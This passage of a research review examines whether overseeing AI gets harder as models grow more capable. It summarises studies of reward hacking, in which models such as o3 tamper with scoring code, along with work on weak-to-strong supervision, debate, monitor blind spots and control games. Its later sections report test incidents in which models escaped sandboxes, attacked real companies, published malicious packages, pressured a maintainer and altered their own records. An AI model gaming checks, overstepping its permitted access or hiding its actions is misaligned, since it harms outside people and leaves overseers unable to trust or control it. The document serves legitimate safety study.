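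"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The true scores of the two models peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy score and true score was about the same for both. If the capability gap between agent and regulator determined the damage, the larger model should have done more. The larger model also gained less from optimization because it started from better answers.

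This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the parity argument. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, and both models used the same search procedure, so the larger one had no better way of looking for flaws in the proxy. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Language models that cheat on tests

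By 2025, language models were exploiting the software that scored them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes many cases involving o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled a function needed to time the program properly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this, it answered no every time.

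METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on a set of software tasks called HCAST. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies about 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 cheated in every run. The agent was the same, so the difference must come from the tasks or the way METR ran them. One likely reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

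People attempting METR's tasks had money at stake, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. Instructions against cheating had little effect on o3. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's figures for one task, in which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the differences could be due to chance.

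*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on multi-step computing tasks that a model could complete honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to train and test a statistical model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that it looked only for a file and three numbers, so it submitted an empty file and made up the numbers. The table ranks the models by success rate on the standard tasks. The hard tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly.

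| Model | Success | Gaming, standard tasks | Gaming, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
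| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

A model's success was a poor predictor of how often it gamed. The three least successful models rarely gamed, but two of the four most successful rarely did either. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful, but only o3 gamed the standard tasks.

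Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3 learned mostly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero gamed over 20 times as often. Their training differed in other ways too, but other pairs of models show the same pattern. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In its eight test settings, a model could, for example, record an invalid sale to reach a quota or summarize an article whose file was empty. In every pair, the later model gamed more, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate quadrupled in coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

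Most of these tricks required little skill, so the increase probably reflects willingness more than ability. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also suggests that models learn a general habit. It trained models on a puzzle where they could override the program that checked their answers, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. There the models used a different trick, writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. The gaming rate of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% at the end.

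Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model both more capable and more inclined to game, so it is hard to attribute a rise in gaming to capability alone. The Claude 4.5 models' low rates of gaming suggest that further training can suppress the inclination, at least on tasks the models can do honestly.

Letting a model reason for longer strengthens it without changing its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort. The effect was weak, and for three of the six models it was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with low or high effort.

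Other studies find less gaming in stronger models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of each feature but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all did very well on the visible tests, and the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. One agent gamed the visible tests by submitting a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But many of the failures were honest attempts whose parts did not work together, so the larger gap between visible and hidden scores in weaker models may reflect lack of skill more than gaming.

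The gap between visible and hidden scores also grew with task size, by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Further search didn't remove the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found no significant trend in gaming over time across developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. They note that gaming may have moved to harder tasks, because their problems stayed the same while models improved. Their results suggest that the choice of problems could matter a lot. OpenAI's coding agent wrote the expected answers into its code 0.7% of the time on 145 clearly stated problems, but did so four times on nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers.

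Thaman's results fit this explanation. All 13 models gamed more on the hard tasks, where a successful honest solution typically took 23 steps, compared with 12 on the others. A model that gets better at a fixed set of tasks has less reason to cheat on them, but developers also give better models harder tasks. Rogero's survey found mixed evidence on whether more capable models game more often, although their gaming methods have become more sophisticated.

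### Jumps and steady trends

None of these studies of language models shows a sudden jump in gaming as the agent gets stronger, but few could have detected one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models only before and after reinforcement learning, which leaves open whether the rate rises smoothly or suddenly in between. *Countdown-Code* measured only three stages of training. According to Rogero, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research found that o3 increasingly favoured the grader over its instructions as training progressed, which suggests a trend but doesn't show whether it was smooth or sudden. Thaman describes a "complexity threshold" above which well-behaved models start to game, but tested only two levels of difficulty, too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise.

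Thaman did find a jump in gaming, but it came from a change in the task rather than a stronger agent. As the number of linked steps in the task increased from one to seven, gaming rose moderately up to four steps, sharply at five, and then levelled off. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the model could not see, so the model could no longer confirm its own work.

Gaming can also distort measurements of capability, and so any trend that relates gaming to capability. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the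 estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### If the regulator updates the proxy

Gao and colleagues also calculate what would happen if developers periodically collected new human judgements and trained a new reward model. If the language model covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the true score under reinforcement learning becomes

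$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. With a single reward model, the score peaks at about 1.36, at a distance of 2.7, and falls back to its starting value by 7.4. If the developers replace the reward model once, halfway to 7.4, the score at 7.4 is about 2.56. If they replace it at regular distance intervals shorter than 7.4, the score keeps rising from one replacement to the next, however far the language model moves. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the regulator only has to update the proxy often enough for the distance the agent moves.

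The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as accurate on the new answers as the first was on the old ones. This assumption would fail if the answers became too hard for people to judge, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Thaman tested a single round of repairs. Stricter checks, protected scoring files and less access to irrelevant data cut the average rate of gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% without making the models less capable, and the success rate hardly changed. But the models had not trained on the repaired tasks, so they had no chance to learn ways around the repairs. Thaman expects such repairs to become less effective as models improve, unless test designers keep revising the tests.

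## Experiments that vary the gap between overseer and AI system

Some experiments come closer to testing the parity argument by varying the ability of the overseer, the AI system it judges, or both. Most use a weaker AI model in place of a human overseer. Researchers can then choose the size of the gap and use problems with known answers, so they can tell when the overseer is wrong.

### Weak teachers and weak judges

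Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model can train a strong one. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. A small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A large model learned from those labels. Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, and calculated how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

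$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the gap was small, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Widening the gap by using a larger student increased the share recovered on language tasks but decreased it on chess puzzles.

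These students weren't trying to game anything, so the results show how much poor supervision hurts performance when the agent is passive. Even so, the students showed something like overoptimization. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned its teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis that attributes the method's limits to the teacher's errors and to training too long on the teacher's labels.

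Another approach is *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is closer to ordinary use, because a person usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with four AI models as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but otherwise it had little or no advantage over the judge alone. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was as easily convinced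 by a wrong choice as by a right one.

Stronger debaters made the judges slightly more accurate, even though they also widened the gap between judge and debater. This is possible because the debater defending the truth improves along with its opponent. Debate can therefore contain a capable system without a capable judge, but only if the debaters don't cooperate against the judge.

### Success rates across an Elo gap

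Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap on a numerical scale. They had AI models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to stop or catch the other, the evader. They rated both with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's score in a game is E_O and the evader's is E_E, the overseer's chance of winning is

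$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_E - E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same score as the evader wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model also had a general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Engels and colleagues expected that a model would need some minimum general ability to play a game at all, that its skill in the game would then rise steadily with general ability, and that its skill would eventually reach a limit.

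They found this pattern in a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. A child who knows this and goes first can beat an opponent of any intelligence, so in some contests a capability gap stops mattering once the weaker side knows enough.

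The four main games were more complicated. The table's last column gives the estimated success rate when the evader's general score is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Evader's skill as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Rises faster than the evader's | Rises | 13.5% |
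| Debate | Pick the true answer | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with hidden harmful behaviour | Barely rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

The games differ so much because general ability improves evasion more in some than in others. Suppose an overseer and an evader are evenly matched when their general scores are equal, and the evader then gains 400 general points. If that gain adds 400 points to the evader's skill in the game, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%. If it adds 200, the chance falls to 24%. If it adds nothing, the overseer still wins half the time, however large the general gap becomes.

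An overseer can have a low success rate for reasons other than the gap. In Wargames, stronger evaders did hardly any better than weak ones, so the overseer's low success rate probably reflects how hard the game is for a weak overseer. In Backdoor Code, stronger evaders did much better, but mainly because they produced working programs more often. Their working programs were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the overseer.

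The high rate for Debate, 51.7%, is also misleading. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so this rate means the judge has almost no useful influence. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

The success rates are also projections. The tested models spanned only 274 general points, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. They also assumed a chain of overseers in which every step has to succeed, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

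Whether a chain helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and skill in the game rises point for point with it. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. But if the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 1% of the time, and two steps of 400 points both succeed only 0.8% of the time. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which they may not be if an early mistake corrupts the later overseers.

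The Elo formula assumes that success falls smoothly as the gap widens, with the overseer's odds dropping tenfold for every 400 points. A sudden collapse would appear only as a poor fit between the formula and the data. There could also be a threshold if evasion requires a minimum ability. An overseer's record against systems below that level would then be weak evidence of how it would perform against systems above it. The projections for the four games leave out such thresholds.

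Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and another AI model judged who had won the Wargames. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so they were much weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

### Missing information and missing instructions

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) varied the overseer and found no clear benefit from greater ability. The "oversight gap" in the title is the difference between a monitor's accuracy and the best accuracy possible with the same information.

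Xu's monitors read an exchange in which an assistant gives a customer a personal detail, and had to decide whether the detail belonged to somebody else. If a customer asks for an address and receives another customer's address, the exchange alone may give no sign of the leak. If the customer receives a blood type instead, the leak is obvious. Let V measure how different exchanges with leaks are from those without, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The best possible accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of exchange, is then

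$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{V}{2}$$

When V is 0, nobody can do better than a coin toss. A 20-line program got a perfect score when V was 1 by checking whether the detail was of the right kind. Nine AI models averaged 60.9% on the same exchanges, each scoring 30 to 49 points below perfect.

The models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the stronger ones did not reliably do better. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15. With nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

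Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the detail was of the right kind for the request. Among the seven models tested both ways, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which removed 61% of the shortfall. The models could therefore make the comparison but usually didn't until prompted. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16-point shortfall, and capability may account for some of it.

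Monitors could detect other leaks only by seeing the same request run again with the other customer's data changed. They averaged 90.0% when they saw the second run and had a rule for comparing the two, and 65.8% when they saw it but had no rule. When told to imagine a second run and apply the rule, they did no better than chance. A more intelligent monitor couldn't have done better without the second run, because a single exchange contained no evidence of the leak.

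This remedy did not work as well when Xu tested whether monitors could tell if a model's verdict merely followed the user's opinion. With a second run and a rule, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% across monitors, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule than without it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Only the second depends on the overseer's ability. Xu's results show how much detectability can matter, but the assistant was not trying to hide its leaks. A capable system that was trying to hide them might reduce V itself by leaking only plausible details.

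Ability did seem to matter when people oversaw a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects.

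| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Success thus rose fairly steadily with skill, but there were only three groups, two of them very small, so a threshold is still possible. Success varied even more by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

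The participants judged their own oversight poorly, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the two. People might therefore scrutinize a highly reliable agent less on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

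### When a second AI model helps the judge

People may be able to oversee a stronger system if another AI model points out its mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about these developments.

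Debate raised individuals' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Chance accuracy is 50%, and even the groups were wrong about a third of the time.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate helped the human judges but not the small models, even though the gap between debater and judge was large for both.

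*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a form of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a critic says whether it agrees, so neither side has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The table shows how much the judge's verdicts improved with a critic over hearing the proposer alone, in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

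| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |

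The critic helped most where the gap in problem-solving was widest, but those pairs also had a different kind of task. Among the coding pairs, it helped only where the gap was smallest. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions predicted the benefit better. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited and failed in the other two. In one of those two, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Because the experiment covered only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

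So far, these experiments suggest that oversight tends to change gradually with the capability gap rather than abruptly at a threshold, and that the size of the change depends heavily on the task. Raising the agent's ability can make oversight harder, as in Backdoor Code, make almost no difference, as in Wargames, or even help, as with larger students on language tasks. Improving the overseer usually helps, as larger reward models did, but it may do little if the overseer lacks the right evidence or instructions, as with Xu's monitors. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's capability and how well its written reasoning can be monitored.

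The evidence against a threshold is weaker than the evidence that results depend on the task. Most of these studies tested only a few gaps, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. The studies also judged separate answers or short games, so they do not cover longer contests, in which the agent could learn what gets past the overseer and the overseer could learn from what it missed. In those contests, a limit on the regulator's capacity could make losses grow without end.

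### Errors that overseer and AI system share

An overseer can be as capable as the system it checks and still fail if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while 33% would be expected by chance. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

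If an AI judge relies on its own knowledge and its own answer is wrong, it will accept the same answer from others and reject the correct one. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An overseer of this kind would penalise a stronger system for being right where the overseer is wrong. Training on the overseer's verdicts could teach the system to imitate its errors.

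Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong student gained more from a weak teacher when the two models differed more, presumably because each knew things the other did not.

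The problem is greatest when a model checks itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and hid which model had given each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

Adding more checkers may not solve this. If each checker independently misses 20% of errors, three together miss only 0.8%. But if 10% of errors fool every checker, at least 10% will get through no matter how many checkers are added. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a similar limit for repeated checks by one model, or by models with the same blind spots. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems.

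Newer AI judges still seem to make correlated errors, though the evidence is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two different kinds of AI judge, including in the companies' more capable models. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some of that overlap would occur by chance. Two judges that each err on a random 20% of cases would both be wrong in 4% of cases, or about 11% of the cases where at least one is wrong.

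Matching the overseer's ability to the agent's may therefore be the wrong goal. A weaker overseer with different blind spots could catch errors that an equally capable but similar one would miss, which supports Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' case for diversity. However, more capable overseers make fewer errors in total, so they may share fewer errors with the agent even if a larger proportion of their errors coincide.

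Xu encountered a shared blind spot when two leading AI models approved an early version of the leak test as sound in all 40 of its subject areas. A simple count, which took far less intelligence than the models had, then revealed a flaw that both had missed. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the exchange. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

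### Checking what the overseer could not produce

The main reason to expect that an overseer can contain an AI system without being as capable is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 do.

Elasky and colleagues measured this advantage in AI models. Debaters that solved 60–74% of the coding and logic problems on their own correctly judged 76–91% of proposed answers. Approving every answer would have given the right verdict about as often as the debaters solved the problems, so the increase is roughly what checking added. However, the advantage also existed in the two pairs where debate failed to help the judge. A strong model's ability to check answers is of little use to a weaker overseer that cannot tell whether to believe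 the model.

Some work is also hard to check. A person can confirm the factors of 8,633 with one calculation, but to confirm that a program has no defects, they have to rule out every way it could fail. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could read every line of the agent's short programs and still missed most of the hidden defects.

Mathematicians can avoid much of this difficulty with a *proof checker*. The author writes a proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program, called the kernel, checks each step. Checking does not require understanding why the proof works or being able to find one, and the kernel rejects an invalid step however brilliant the author is. People need to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect, and not the system that wrote the proof.

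In 2026 AI systems used proof checkers to establish results that people had not been able to prove. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long solving a certain logic problem must take, on which many results in computer science depended. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a formal language and proof checker. Lean's kernel, which checked the proof, is vastly less capable than the AI that produced it, so this is a clear case of reliable oversight across a very large gap.

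But the kernel only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, together with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that deletes the whole list could come with a valid proof, because an empty list has nothing out of order. To rule this out, the company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

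The formal statement is thus a proxy, and a capable system may find ways to satisfy it that the people who wrote it did not foresee. Checking the statement is usually far easier than checking the proof, since a statement of a few lines can have a proof of thousands of pages, but it can still take expertise. In October 2026, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). Only people who know the subject can judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind.

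For many of the goals people give AI systems, nobody knows how to state exactly what counts as success. A company can specify what it means for a list to be in order, but not what it means for medical advice to be good for a patient. In those cases the overseer still has to rely on judgement, so its ability matters more.

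## Observations of AI systems in testing and use

In 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people during cybersecurity tests that the testers had thought were safe. The incidents were not controlled experiments, but real organisations were overseeing the models, and nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. The incidents help show whether overseers lose control because an AI system out-plans them or because the overseers make simpler mistakes.

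The cases are not a random sample. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its incidents by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Any failures that left no trace, or that other companies did not disclose, are missing.

### Attacks on real companies

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret data called the flag. Capturing the flag is a proxy for skill at attacking the systems the testers prepared, so a model that searches for the flag on somebody else's computers is gaming the test.

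On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found, and in September Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed:

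- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and carried on in all four after its written reasoning had recognised that the company was real.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the intended one, and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.
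- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

In each case, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

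The models didn't have to out-plan Anthropic to get onto the internet, because the connection was open and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew it. Nobody was watching the logs as the tests ran. In the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models broke into company systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had noticed nothing. A careful check of the connection would probably have prevented all four incidents, however capable the models were. OpenAI's incident is a better example of out-planning, because its models found a way out that nobody knew existed.

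Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking as the evidence that its targets were real grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to conclude that it came from real systems. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

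Biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the incident records, and those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's own account that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A rate of one in 100 million runs would understate the risk when a model has an open internet connection and is told to attack something. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and probably few of those met both conditions. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

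### An attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs (about 21%). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The other five models took no such action in 44 runs.

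In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left messages and accounts that later agents working on the same task found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

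Much of the fault lay in how AISI set up and monitored the test. AISI had no monitoring built for the test, so it didn't notice the activity, which began on 25 July, until a general security alert flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. It then stopped every run within about an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

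AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This supports a modest version of the parity argument, since the regulator's precautions fell behind the agent's capability. But AISI could tighten those precautions once it saw the problem, and the maintainer stopped the attack by refusing suspicious code, without having to match the model's skill at hacking. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success. A more capable agent might write code that looks less suspicious.

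In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added signs that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But even after 16 edits, it attacked in every trial when it simply resumed the task. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

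Five of the six other models in this experiment also attacked often in conditions where they said an attack would do harm. An overseer who relies on a model's answers about harm may therefore learn little about how it will act.

Faulty tests seem to lead to gaming more generally. In July, AISI described a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert. This is consistent with the controlled experiments in which models gamed more on harder tasks.

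### Better conduct and more suspicion

Newer Claude models have behaved much better in tests. In one, Anthropic deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggests that greater capability does not always weaken containment.

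Models have also become more likely to suspect they are being tested over the same period. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's audits. In these audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looks for signs that awareness of a test affected the model's choice. The table lists these figures alongside the sandbox results and the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident.

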